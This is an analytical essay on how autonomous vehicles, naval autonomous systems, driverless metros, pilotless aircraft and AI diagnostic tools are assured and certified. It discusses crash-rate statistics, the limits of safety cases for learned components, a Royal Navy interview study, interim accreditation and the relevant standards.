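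*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco and found that Waymo's was below that of human ride-hailing drivers and Cruise's was well above it. The estimates were rough because each company had driven about a million driverless miles or fewer. Even so, the two fleets had very different records doing the same job in the same city, so an approving body has to judge each system on its own evidence.

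### Errors that crash rates miss

In 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly made mistakes that few competent drivers would make. Stillman reported in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that the company had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. NHTSA's head told driverless car companies to fix problems that made their cars obstruct emergency crews, who have nobody to spare to move a car.

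Almost none of this appears in the crash rates. The comparison leaves out freeways, and federal data contained no crashes in Phoenix connected with freeway construction. If a taxi blocks a fire engine, someone may die in a burning building even though there was no collision. To match police records, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car, so it leaves out a crash in which a driver swerves around a stopped taxi and hits a lamp post.

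A fleet can have a low average injury rate and still make a systematic error. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles, illegally passes one bus in ten, and hits a child on one in every 20,000 of those passes. The fleet would then hit a child about once in a billion miles. Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, it would illegally pass more than 5,000 buses and have a 76% chance of never hitting a child. Its injury rate would still look excellent. But if every car in the United States had the same fault, they would hit about 3,000 children a year.

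Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, but for different reasons and at different times. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same situation until the company corrects it. This makes a fault more dangerous in a large fleet, but also easier to repair, because one update can correct every car, which isn't possible with human drivers.

*Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among engineers who said that a vehicle that handles routine driving but fails in unusual merges may still be an unacceptable risk. Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Infobae that dashboards of average figures can serve as publicity that plays down such cases. Averages can indeed hide these failures, but a raw crash count can just as easily exaggerate the danger. Infobae also reports that Waymo had 797 crashes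 in six months under the federal rules, but about 41% of Waymo's reported collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

A certifier needs evidence that the car has a low injury rate and, separately, that it handles the situations in which a failure would be intolerable. Engineers can write down a rule that the car must stop for a school bus, then test the car thousands of times on a closed road. NHTSA is planning tests of this kind, which it calls "behavioral competencies", and hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends.

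### Releasing a car in stages

Waymo's injury figures became available only after the public had shared the road with its cars for years. Developers limit the risk by releasing a car in stages and gathering evidence at each stage for the next.

In the early stage, a trained test driver sits at the wheel. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven this way. It includes simulated collisions, which estimate what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. Those miles were enough to detect moderate or large differences in minor collisions but not in severe ones.

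The company then removes the driver in a small area and expands from there. Waymo drove only 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020. By 2024 it was driving 20.9 million a year there, 13.5 million in San Francisco and 5 million in Los Angeles. The table applies the rule of three to human drivers' rates for crashes of different severity. The rate for serious injuries is Waymo's benchmark, and the others come from Teoh and colleagues.

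| Crash | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the police | 4.06 | 740,000 |
| Injury | 1.49 | 2 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Fatal | 0.022 | 136 million |

The 74,000 miles driven in 2020 were therefore a tenth of what even the mildest category requires. But a small stage also limits the harm that unsafe cars can do. Cars with ten times the injury crash rate of human drivers would have had about one such crash in those miles, and nearly 600 in the 39 million miles driven in 2024.

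The safety of driverless cars has to be partly re-established in each new city. In an earlier set of figures, Waymo reported no serious crashes in Atlanta, where it expected human drivers to have had 1.2. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of having none. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a slightly higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, but the finding was based on two crashes.

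The ethical objection to this process is that a passenger chooses to ride in a driverless taxi, but the cyclist beside it has not agreed to take part in a test. Medical researchers would need permission from the people they put at risk. GHSA, the association of American state road safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study, which found that releasing driverless cars once they are slightly better than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

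That argument works once there is good reason to think the cars are better. Nobody knows this at the start, and the people of San Francisco shared their streets with Cruise's cars as well as Waymo's. The objection is therefore strongest where a company expands quickly on little evidence, and weaker against a small trial of a car that has already passed demanding tests elsewhere.

Such tests can reject a bad system cheaply and without exposing the public to it. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system had 6 of the 14 abilities tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A system close to human performance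 could pass the same tests and still need millions of miles on the road to show whether it is better or worse than a human driver.

Staged release also requires somebody to notice in time when a stage is going badly. Teoh and colleagues published their results in July 2026, using crashes up to the end of 2024. Waymo had driven more than four-fifths of its driverless miles after that period. The researchers also consider their method of reading every crash description unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS wants operators to report their mileage every month, by place and by whether a person was supervising, so that researchers can calculate crash rates as soon as the reports come in.

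## How assurance gaps arise: engineering analysis and the Royal Navy interviews

Waymo could narrow its assurance gap by driving hundreds of millions of miles. A navy that wants ten autonomous ships can't collect evidence on that scale, so its safety case has to rely mainly on engineering argument. Software engineers have a standard pattern for such arguments, but several parts of it fail when a system includes a learned component. Interviews with the Royal Navy and its suppliers help explain why organisations propose and fund systems with this problem.

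### The 4+1 principles

Industries have different software safety standards, but researchers at the University of York identified four principles that the standards share, plus one that governs how thoroughly engineers apply the others:

- Engineers define safety requirements that cover everything the software could contribute to a hazard.
- The requirements keep their intent as engineers break them down into more detailed ones.
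- The finished software satisfies the requirements.
- Engineers find and deal with any hazardous behaviour that their own design introduces.
- Plus one: the confidence in all of this matches the software's contribution to the overall risk.

Engineers can follow all five when they build a ship's automated fire system. They start from hazards, such as a fire that burns unnoticed, and write a requirement for each. They turn the requirements into rows of a table and the table into code. With ten on/off sensors the table has 1,024 rows, so a tester can try every one. The engineers also look for faults they have introduced, such as a program that freezes when fifty alarms arrive at once. If a failure could kill people, they check more thoroughly.

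In their 2026 analysis, Burton and colleagues argue that learned autonomy falls short of every one of these principles. The first difficulty is that engineers can write requirements only for hazards they have thought of, while an autonomous system has to act in situations nobody listed. Fraunhofer IKS (2022), a German research institute, uses Burton's term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. One cause of this gap is that the machine takes over decisions people used to make. A driver can usually tell whether someone at the kerb wants to cross or is waiting for a bus, and car makers didn't have to specify that judgement while people drove.

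The intent of a requirement is also hard to preserve when a learned component has to implement it, since nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) proposed a compromise for ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics. Engineers would write the strongest partial specification they could and add a specification for the training and test data. The partial specification might include the rule that no pedestrian is ten metres tall. The rest of the requirement's meaning depends on which photographs the engineers collect, so leaving out wheelchair users would change the requirement even if its wording stayed the same.

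Testing can then give only statistical evidence that the finished component satisfies its requirements. A tester can run all 1,024 rows of the fire table but only a sample of possible street scenes, and that sample has to represent the streets where the car will drive.

Hazards introduced by a neural network's design are hard to find because nobody can read the design. In a conventional program, a reviewer can point to the line that divides by zero. But if a detector has learned to recognise pedestrians partly by the pavement under their feet, that flaw is spread over millions of parameters. Researchers discovered the Go program KataGo's weakness against rings of stones only by training another program to look for weaknesses.

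Integrity levels are supposed to match confidence to risk by requiring more work on more dangerous software. One common measure of that work is the share of a program's branches that the tests have executed. Many neural networks perform the same sequence of arithmetic on every input, so a test with a single photograph can execute every branch, although the tester learns almost nothing from it. A developer can therefore complete the work required at the strictest level without gaining the confidence that the level is meant to represent.

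### From a pedestrian crossing to a single picture

Suppose a car must not hit anyone on a pedestrian crossing. If it is travelling at 50 km/h, takes one second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it stops in about 33 metres. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives a requirement that would suit this car: when it is 50 metres from the crossing, the object detection component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. The argument so far is conventional, because the physics of braking connects the vehicle's requirement to the component's.

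Engineers next write a requirement for the model, which processes one picture at a time. They have to decide what distance counts as "close to", how large an error in position they can accept, and how often the model may miss a pedestrian. Suppose they require it to detect pedestrians in 95% of the pictures in which they appear.

The car takes about 1.2 seconds to cover the 17 metres between the 50-metre point and the last point at which it can stop. A camera that takes ten pictures a second gives the model 12 chances to detect the pedestrian in that time. If each miss were independent of the others, the model would practically never miss the same pedestrian 12 times, so the car would almost always stop. But another model with the same 95% score might detect 19 people out of 20 in every picture and never detect the twentieth, who is wearing a dark coat in front of a dark hedge. A car using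 that model would fail to brake in time for one pedestrian in 20.

The argument fails here because the score for single pictures doesn't determine what the car will do. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, described this as a general weakness of safety cases for automated driving. The safety requirements apply to the whole vehicle, but the proposed safety cases for learned components concern the component's performance, and no argument connects the two. They proposed a template for the connecting argument and tried it in a detailed case study. With a template, engineers can see what they have to justify, but they still have to find facts such as how often a miss persists from one picture to the next.

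*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a safety case for an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. It breaks the system's safety requirement into two requirements for the learned component. The component must recognise pedestrians satisfactorily, and it must reject input that doesn't resemble its training data so that the car doesn't brake for things that aren't there. Its evidence that these two requirements faithfully represent the original is a Fagan inspection, a formal review in which colleagues read the documents and look for defects.

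Such reviews catch many mistakes, but they depend on what the reviewers know about roads. For example, a reviewer would have to notice that the two requirements can conflict. Someone in a carnival costume may not resemble the people in the training data, and a system that rejects the image may fail to brake for them.

### Three sources of uncertainty

Burton and colleagues trace the uncertainty in these arguments to complexity in the environment, in what the system can observe and in the system itself. The environment at the crossing contains more kinds of people and events than anyone could list, and it changes, as it did when electric scooters appeared. The system cannot see everything, because a parked van hides part of the pavement. The system also adds uncertainty, because a learned model's output can change abruptly when the image changes slightly.

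The parts of a system can also interact in ways that nobody predicted. A planner that brakes whenever the detector reports low confidence may be sensible on its own, and so may a detector that readily reports low confidence, but together they could make a car brake constantly in traffic. Engineers call such behaviour emergent. SCSC's *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Engineered Complex Systems* (2026) argues that traditional tools cannot adequately analyse today's complex systems, partly because examining the individual components does not explain emergent behaviour.

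In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) found the problem especially acute for the hazards covered by ISO 21448, which arise without any component failing. Engineers can use the records of similar cameras to estimate how often a camera will fail, but they have no such records for a working camera and computer that together mistake a pedestrian for a signpost.

Separating the sources of uncertainty is useful because reducing one can increase another. A second type of sensor improves observation but makes the system more complex, because the software has to select which reading to use when the sensors disagree. Barriers simplify the environment without complicating the software, but a taxi company cannot fence off a city's streets.

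Burton and colleagues also use INSYTE, a framework that describes an AI system along several dimensions, as a rough measure of how assurable the system is. A profile is more informative than a single score because one very difficult dimension can make a safety case fail, however easy the others are. The profile indicates where evidence will be hard to obtain, but two systems with the same profile could have very different failure rates. The table makes a similar rough comparison using the three sources of uncertainty.

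| System | Environment | Observation | The system itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated railway | Fenced track | Signals track every train | Fixed rules |
| Inspection robot | Mapped site with trained staff | Can stop and look again | Learned vision, simple movements |
| City taxi | Open streets | Other vehicles hide people | Several learned components, frequent updates |
| Warship's autonomous fire control | Damaged ship under attack | Fire may destroy the sensors | Learned model connected to much of the ship |

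Systems further down the table need more evidence, and their developers have fewer ways to get it. The railway and the fire control system might both be sold as "autonomous", so the label is little help in planning how to assure them.

### Twenty interviews about autonomy

Peter Spayne, a weapon engineer in the Royal Navy, reached the same problem from the user's side. He began by asking how people could come to trust lethal autonomous weapons. *What Does Trust Mean in the Context of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems?* (Spayne, 2023) approached that question through psychology and engineering. Spayne and colleagues then compared assurance methods from fields including space, medical technology and cars. They found that organisations were proposing autonomous systems that nobody could adequately assure, and they redirected the research to address this.

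The 20 interviewees came from the Ministry of Defence and industry. Many had detailed knowledge of naval weapons such as Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles, but most confused automated functions like these with autonomy. The meaning of "autonomy" has also changed. By earlier standards, the V2 rocket of the Second World War counted as the first autonomous weapon, because its altimeters, gyroscope and other instruments adjusted its flight. Engineers would now call it automatic or automated.

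Spayne and colleagues partly blame misleading scales of autonomy, including one from the International Maritime Organization that mostly grades types of remote control. Their own scale adds to the problem. It uses "conditional" for a system that operates independently within a defined environment, such as a driverless car on a racetrack. In the UK government's defence AI strategy, "conditional autonomy" means that an operator selects an action and the system carries it out under supervision. A supplier and a naval officer who agree on "conditional autonomy" could therefore still disagree about who chooses the ship's actions.

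Because of this confusion, some developers of autonomous ships and cars assumed that their machines would never need manual control, so they left out the controls, comforts and life-support systems that a crew would need. They later had to add them or abandon their trials. The interviewees all agreed that an operator should be able to adjust the level of autonomy as the situation changes.

Twenty interviews can show that such misunderstandings exist, but not how common they are. If "most" means 11 of the 20 people, even a random sample would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 32% to 77%. Experts and governments also disagree on the definition, so the interviewees may have been using a different one rather than making a mistake. The accounts of missing controls are stronger evidence because they describe what happened to particular projects. But they are anonymous, so outsiders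 can't check how much the missing controls contributed to each delay.

### A third approval and its layers

Spayne and colleagues picture the approvals for equipment and for its operators as two circles that move toward each other and overlap as autonomy increases. The proposed third approval, "safe to operate itself safely", covers the overlap.

The 2024 paper divides the work into eight layers.

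| Layer | What the assessors do |
|---|---|
| Computation | Check individual calculations where practicable |
| Architecture | Check the conventional hardware and software around the model |
| Platform | Set the system's boundaries, analyse its conventional risks and set requirements for its operators |
| System of systems | Identify the people and machines it may interact with, whether intended or not |
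| Operating environment | Define the environment and find live data for improving the model |
| Data | Validate the training data, data from third parties and the simulated training environment |
| Deployment | Monitor the system in use and update its assurance |
| Real-world impact | Assess the social, political and economic effects |

*Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) criticises safety assurance for often concentrating on technical measures such as overall performance, even though the system works among people and organisations. The proposed layers would include those people and organisations, making the assessment much broader than a test of the model alone.

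The layers set out what assessors should examine, but not how much evidence is enough, and they don't remove the technical difficulties. Spayne and colleagues note that a complex system typically contains billions of computations, so checking them individually will rarely be practical. They recommend concentrating on the training data and on monitoring whether the system responds as expected. That works when somebody knows which response to expect. On the burning ship, two experienced chief engineers might disagree about whether to seal the compartment, and then there would be no agreed answer to compare with the model's.

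The framework is also at an early stage. According to Cranfield University, where Spayne is carrying out the research, it provoked "fierce debate" at conferences and was to be tested in workshops before final publication. A similar proposal, *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026), tries to combine the assurance of people, software and machine learning. It has not yet been peer reviewed, but it suggests that people outside the navy also see the need for a combined approach.

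### Interim accreditation

Under the proposal, a new system would at first receive only interim accreditation, for use in a specific environment. Operators would monitor it and feed the results back into the assessment. Full accreditation would follow after extensive use with consistently safe results, and the authority could withdraw it at any time. Navies similarly give newly qualified officers limited duties and then extend them.

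The record would accumulate slowly. If a navy operated ten autonomous minehunters for 2,000 hours a year each, a year without a dangerous failure would support a claim, by the rule of three, of no more than one failure in about 6,700 hours. A claim of one in 100,000 hours would take 15 such years. Under the proposal, live data would also go back to the people who prepare the training data, so that they can adapt the model to its surroundings. Since each retraining puts part of the old record in doubt, frequent retraining may improve the ships but delay their full accreditation.

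Spayne and colleagues recommend reserving autonomy mainly for emergencies, such as when the operator is incapacitated. This limits the harm a bad system can do, but it also produces very little operational evidence. If ten ships each used a function twice a year, it would take 150 years without a failure to support a claim that the function fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. Its developers would have to rely on simulated emergencies instead, and someone would have to show that those resemble real ones.

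Interim accreditation also requires an acceptable way to use the system while the evidence is still weak. A minehunter can search a quiet bay with a crew standing by, but nobody can test the fire control model by sealing engineers inside a compartment. A system may never leave the interim stage if its dangerous decisions arise only in real emergencies that can't be simulated faithfully.

### How well the study supports "never"

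That last case is probably the strongest argument for "never", but the paper does not make it. The claim that some systems will never be certified appears in the abstract, as part of a preliminary analysis. The paper does not identify a system that an authority refused to certify or give a test for recognising one. Its closing recommendation is also weaker, calling the widespread purchase of systems intended to be autonomous "unviable at this time". A navy can act on that judgement now and revise it in five years.

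The study most strongly supports the claim that there is no accepted method, since neither the equipment authorities nor the training authorities can assess a model. This finding concerns how the Ministry of Defence is currently organised, and the paper proposes a way to change that. Interim accreditation also implies that some evidence is unavailable before use, but this would delay full certification rather than make it impossible.

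The claim that the necessary property cannot be proved has less support. The argument from unpredictable responses does not establish it, because Spayne and colleagues accept that repeated satisfactory performance can still justify relying on a system. Interviews could not settle the question either, because they show what experienced people believe, and whether a property can be proved is a mathematical question.

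### Project Mosquito and the cost of assurance

The argument about cost depends heavily on a single news article. Spayne and colleagues write that the expense of assurance has stopped autonomous systems at the concept stage, and that a system is unlikely to reach production unless a critical safety function requires autonomy. For both claims they cite an Airforce Technology report (2022) on the cancellation of Project Mosquito.

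Mosquito was to be an uncrewed combat aircraft that flew at high speed alongside fighter jets. BBC's *Ministry of Defence* reported that the ministry announced the £30 million contract in January 2021 and that Spirit AeroSystems in Belfast led the work. A demonstrator was due to fly by the end of 2023, but the ministry cancelled the project in June 2022, at the design stage. The article quotes an industry analyst who thought cost was one of the main reasons. It does not mention assurance or certification.

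The Royal Air Force's own announcement is a better source for the decision. A review had concluded that smaller, cheaper aircraft could provide more useful capability for the money. The office in charge gave a similar reason in Shephard's *RCO defends Project Mosquito cancellation, claiming investment stopped making sense* (2022). Jennings (2022), in *Farnborough 2022*, reported that the head of the air force also wanted to bring drones into service faster than Mosquito would have allowed. The air force's announcement does not mention assurance either.

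The expected price may have included the cost of assurance, but the smaller uncrewed aircraft would also have needed approval. Mosquito is good evidence that an expensive uncrewed aircraft can lose to cheaper ones, but it reveals almost nothing about the cost of certifying autonomy. The same article gives a more relevant example, Mantis, an earlier British drone that appears to have lost out to the American Reaper. Crews fly the Reaper from the ground, so remote control met the need.

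Assurance may still be very expensive. Spayne and colleagues point out that the platform, the software that hosts the model and the individual computations may need separate assurance, which would multiply the work. This is a plausible reason to expect high costs, but a decision on a particular ship would need a cost estimate.

### Ambition first, assessment later

Organisations commit themselves to systems they can't yet assure partly because they set their ambitions before the methods exist. Technical difficulty doesn't explain these commitments. Britain published its defence AI strategy in 2022. The Ministry of Defence's subsequent directive on dependable AI, *JSP 936 Part 1*, left the detailed guidance to be developed during 2024, with preliminary material such as question sets for AI assurance in the meantime. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report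 2025* was still describing work to put governance, risk management, training and accountabilities in place.

Cranfield University's statement that "no policy exists" where the assessment of people and the certification of machines overlap is therefore too broad if it means policy on military AI in general. It is more plausible if it means only policy on certifying a machine's judgement.

The navy has not waited for that task to be finished. In 2026, Forces News reported that the navy's head, Sir Gwyn Jenkins, was planning a fleet of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems and expected future warships to be unable to "fight and survive" without uncrewed support. Even if he is right about the threat, a military need for a system does not make it easier to assure, and it puts pressure on assessors to accept whatever evidence is available.

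Assessors also need to be involved early, because changes to a nearly finished ship are very expensive. The developers who left out manual controls ran into this problem. An assessor could have asked at the design stage what would happen when the software stopped working. Spayne and colleagues want the organisation to settle its definitions, requirements and governance before procurement begins, and to map the other systems and people involved before assessing the risks. The Ministry of Defence's acquisition safety policy, *JSP 376*, likewise makes safety part of investment approval and warns against treating it as a separate element of a programme. The policy addresses the right problem, but its existence doesn't show that projects follow it.

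Responsibility is also divided. Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), which buys equipment for the armed forces, lists in *SEP Leaflet 17 2023* (2025) five titles that different regulations use for the person accountable for "operate safely", from "operating duty holder" to "lead user". The different titles cause little trouble when everyone knows what a driver or a gunner does, but they matter more when a decision depends on the model, its training data, the sensors and the crew's instructions, each with a different owner.

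The UK's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* states that accountability for military effects can never be delegated to a machine. A person must therefore accept the risk, possibly without the knowledge needed to judge it.

A third approval could cover that knowledge, but it would also create new boundaries between the authorities' responsibilities. Suppose salt on a camera lens causes a model to misclassify a fishing boat as a buoy. The equipment authority might call this a model failure, the new authority might call it poor maintenance, and the training authority might say nobody told the crew how clean the lens had to be. The three authorities would need to agree in advance who has to show that the model can handle a dirty lens.

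### York's barriers and ways to narrow the gap

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York maintains *Critical Barriers to Assurance and Regulation (C-BARs)*, a list of 14 problems that developers and regulators have to solve for particular systems or industries. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Open questions |
|---|---|
| Evidence before use | How to verify the system, how to validate it, when simulation is sufficient, and whether the training and test data cover the environment |
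| Limits of use | How to detect a limit and withdraw safely before reaching it, how to reuse a system in a new setting, and how to assure one that keeps learning |
| People | How to hand back control, how to keep supervisors attentive, and how to prevent injuries when people and powerful robots touch |
| Other machines | How to make sure that individually safe systems are safe together |
| Regulators and the public | Which decisions need explaining, what accident investigators need to know, and how to estimate and accept the risk |

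Nearly all of these are questions about missing methods, so the list supports "cannot be certified yet" much more than "can never be certified". The centre also says these barriers can cause opposite errors. Sometimes an authority withholds approval because nobody has solved the problem, which can keep a safe system out of use. In other cases it approves a system that nobody has an agreed way of assessing, because the rules provide no grounds for rejecting it, and that system may be dangerous.

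The UK government's introductory guide, *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, presents a similar choice between using a system too soon, which it labels "unsafe", and using it too late, which it labels a "missed opportunity". The label for using a system too soon should be "not shown to be safe".

Burton and colleagues argue that engineers can narrow these gaps. A developer can often begin by changing the requirement. If the car at the crossing is limited to 30 km/h, it stops in about 15 metres instead of 33. The detector could then work from 25 metres instead of 50, and at half the distance a pedestrian fills about four times as many pixels. The car also does less damage if the detector fails. The slower journey may be acceptable for a shuttle on a university campus but not for a taxi on a main road.

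Developers can also give part of the work to something easier to assure. The AMLAS guidance recommends taking redundancy into account when setting requirements for a learned component, because a conventional backup may reduce what the component has to achieve. It says the same of human oversight but warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. A safety case that assumed perfect supervision would have been badly wrong in the track experiment where 28% of drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at.

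New methods may eventually allow more demanding uses. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) updated York's guidance for whole systems in July 2026, and the SCSC's guidance offers tools to replace or supplement the traditional ones. These help a developer organise a safety case and find gaps in it, but somebody still has to measure how often the detector at the pedestrian crossing misses the same person in 12 consecutive pictures.

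## Civil systems that were approved, restricted or refused

Approving bodies have accepted several systems that work without a person making each decision, even though general problems of assurance remain unsolved. The table compares a driverless metro line, an aircraft without a pilot and a program that diagnoses eye disease.

| | Paris Metro line 14 | EHang EH216-S | IDx-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered service or approved | 1998 | 2023 | 2018 |
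| Function | Drives trains and keeps them apart | Carries two passengers along a pre-set route | Decides whether a patient with diabetes should see an eye specialist |
| Environment | Separate track with doors along the platforms | Planned routes, with staff watching from the ground | Primary care clinics using one model of camera |
| Learned component | None | None that the approval is known to depend on | Neural networks that find signs of disease in photographs |
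| Main evidence | Proofs about the software, fail-safe equipment and tests | Laboratory, ground and flight tests under special conditions | A clinical trial with 900 patients |

### A metro that can stop

Line 14 opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. It is automated rather than autonomous because its designers fixed its responses in advance, which made it practical to prove that its code met the specification. They used the B method, in which engineers write a mathematical specification, refine it into code in steps, and prove that each version satisfies the one before it.

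A simplified railway shows how such a proof works. The track is divided into blocks, and no block may ever hold two trains. The software lets a train enter a block only if the block is empty. If every block holds at most one train now, the same is true after any permitted move, because the train enters an empty block and no other block gains a train. The requirement therefore holds however many moves the trains make.

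Abrial, who created the method, gave figures for line 14 in *Formal Methods in Industry* (2006). The proved software came to 86,000 lines of code and needed 27,800 proofs. Tools completed about 92% of them automatically, and engineers spent about seven person-months on the rest.

The proof assumes that the software has correct information about which blocks are empty, and railway engineers design their equipment so that most errors in this information are harmless. On many lines, a weak current runs through the rails of each block, and a train's wheels short-circuit it. The signalling system treats a block as occupied when it detects no current, so a broken wire stops traffic instead of causing a collision. Stopping a train can still be dangerous in some places, because passengers may have to leave it in a smoky tunnel, and control-centre staff have to plan for that.

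### A passenger aircraft without a pilot

An aircraft in flight cannot make itself safe by stopping, as a train can. China's civil aviation authority nevertheless approved the design of the EH216-S, a small electric aircraft with 16 propellers, issuing its type certificate in October 2023. The aircraft has no pilot on board, and its passengers have no controls. It follows a route that staff load before take-off, and people on the ground monitor the flight and can intervene. Because ordinary airworthiness rules are written for aircraft with pilots, the authority had written special conditions for this model in 2022.

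EHang, the manufacturer, says it made more than 40,000 test flights. Even if all of them had used the final design without a dangerous failure, the rule of three would support a claim of at most one such failure in about 13,000 flights, or about 3,300 hours at 15 minutes a flight. The European conditions for similar aircraft, published in 2019, allow at most 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for those that carry paying passengers or fly over towns. Flight tests cannot establish a rate close to that, so the claim would have to rely on analysis of the parts and their redundancy, such as whether the aircraft can still land after losing a propeller. The full analysis for the EH216-S is not public, so outsiders can't judge its strength.

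The authority certified the first two operators only in March 2025, initially for sightseeing flights. The case shows that a passenger aircraft can be certified without a pilot. It is weak evidence about autonomy, because people choose the route and the aircraft follows it.

### A diagnosis without a doctor

IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic retinopathy, depends on a learned component for its main function. Diabetic retinopathy is damage caused by diabetes to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the program to detect "more than mild" retinopathy in adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with it. A member of the clinic's staff photographs both eyes, and no doctor has to interpret the photographs. The program recommends either a visit to a specialist or another test in a year,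 or it reports that the photographs are not good enough.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the evidence. The trial enrolled 900 patients at 10 clinics, where staff operated the camera after brief training. Certified photographers also took more detailed images of each patient, which an independent reading centre graded to establish the correct diagnosis. The researchers decided in advance that the program had to detect more than 85% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and clear more than 82.5% of people without it (its specificity).

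Complete results were available for 819 patients. The program detected 173 of the 198 who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. Adjusted for the deliberate recruitment of some high-risk patients, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. The measured sensitivity met the target, but its 95% interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be below the target.

In a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, testing 1,000 patients would refer about 87 of the 100 affected patients to a specialist and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 of the 900 patients without the disease. A failure rate of one in eight would be unacceptable for brakes, but it is easier to accept here because retinopathy usually develops over years, patients are due for another test in 12 months, and many people with diabetes were not having their eyes examined at all. Yearly testing is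 a limited safeguard, however, because a program that misses an unusual lesion may miss it again.

The modest target also made the trial feasible. To show that the program misses fewer than one in 10,000 patients with the disease, the developer would have had to test about 30,000 such patients without missing any.

### What the standards exclude

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For functions in continuous use, SIL 1 permits between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 4, the strictest, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. The 2010 edition's list of software design techniques includes using artificial intelligence to correct faults, which it marks "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. It makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1.

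This is narrower than a ban on AI. The entry concerns software that decides how to recover from a fault, not software that recognises pedestrians, and a developer may use a technique that is not recommended if an assessor accepts the reasons. The boundary is still sensible, because about 10⁻⁵ per hour is the strictest failure rate that a developer can demonstrate by failure-free operation before use. Above SIL 1, confidence has to come largely from how engineers specified and built the software, which is where learned components are weakest.

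ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review it under existing functional-safety standards. A small decision tree that an inspector can read like a table could qualify.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would provide the necessary confidence.
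- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and nobody can identify a sufficient set of additional methods.

Class III is a formal category for technologies that have no accepted method yet. A technology can leave it when researchers find one.

The report also covers how a system uses the technology. Suppose a learned planner moves a robot arm inside a cage, and a light curtain cuts the power whenever someone reaches in. As long as the curtain and the power switch work, no mistake by the planner can make the arm hit a person. Engineers can assess the curtain and switch by conventional means, so they don't need to prove anything about the planner. This approach doesn't work for a robot that has to hand tools to a person.

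The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. An assessor can check a product against requirements, which a purely informative report doesn't allow. That should help with Class II, but requiring an adequate method doesn't help a Class III developer who doesn't have one.

Aviation authorities exclude AI that learns during operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. It excludes more independent systems and models that keep learning in service. In November 2025, the agency proposed formal provisions on trustworthy AI, again beginning with assistance and teaming. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes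 "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. It prefers to start with low-risk uses.

Systems that keep learning in service are excluded because the authority approves a specific version of an aircraft's software. If a landing system adjusted its parameters after every landing, each aircraft in a fleet would soon have slightly different software, and none would have the approved version. A manufacturer can still improve the system by recording landings, retraining the model on the ground and submitting the new version for approval, but this takes longer.

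Outright refusals are harder to find, since a developer who expects one can withdraw or never apply. In December 2024, the US regulator for commercial trucks refused a request from Waymo and Aurora, a driverless truck company, to use lights on the cab in place of warning triangles. A driver who stops on the roadside has to put out the triangles, which a truck with nobody aboard can't do. The regulator decided that the companies had not shown an equal level of safety, though nobody had established that the lights were dangerous. In October 2025, it gave Aurora a temporary waiver to use them.

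### Global rules for driverless cars

A car on open streets shares the road with other traffic and has little time to correct a mistake. Road regulators have responded with rules that require the manufacturer to argue that the car is safe and then keep checking it in use. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations voted for the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft took about ten years and emphasised a safety case rather than a single performance threshold.

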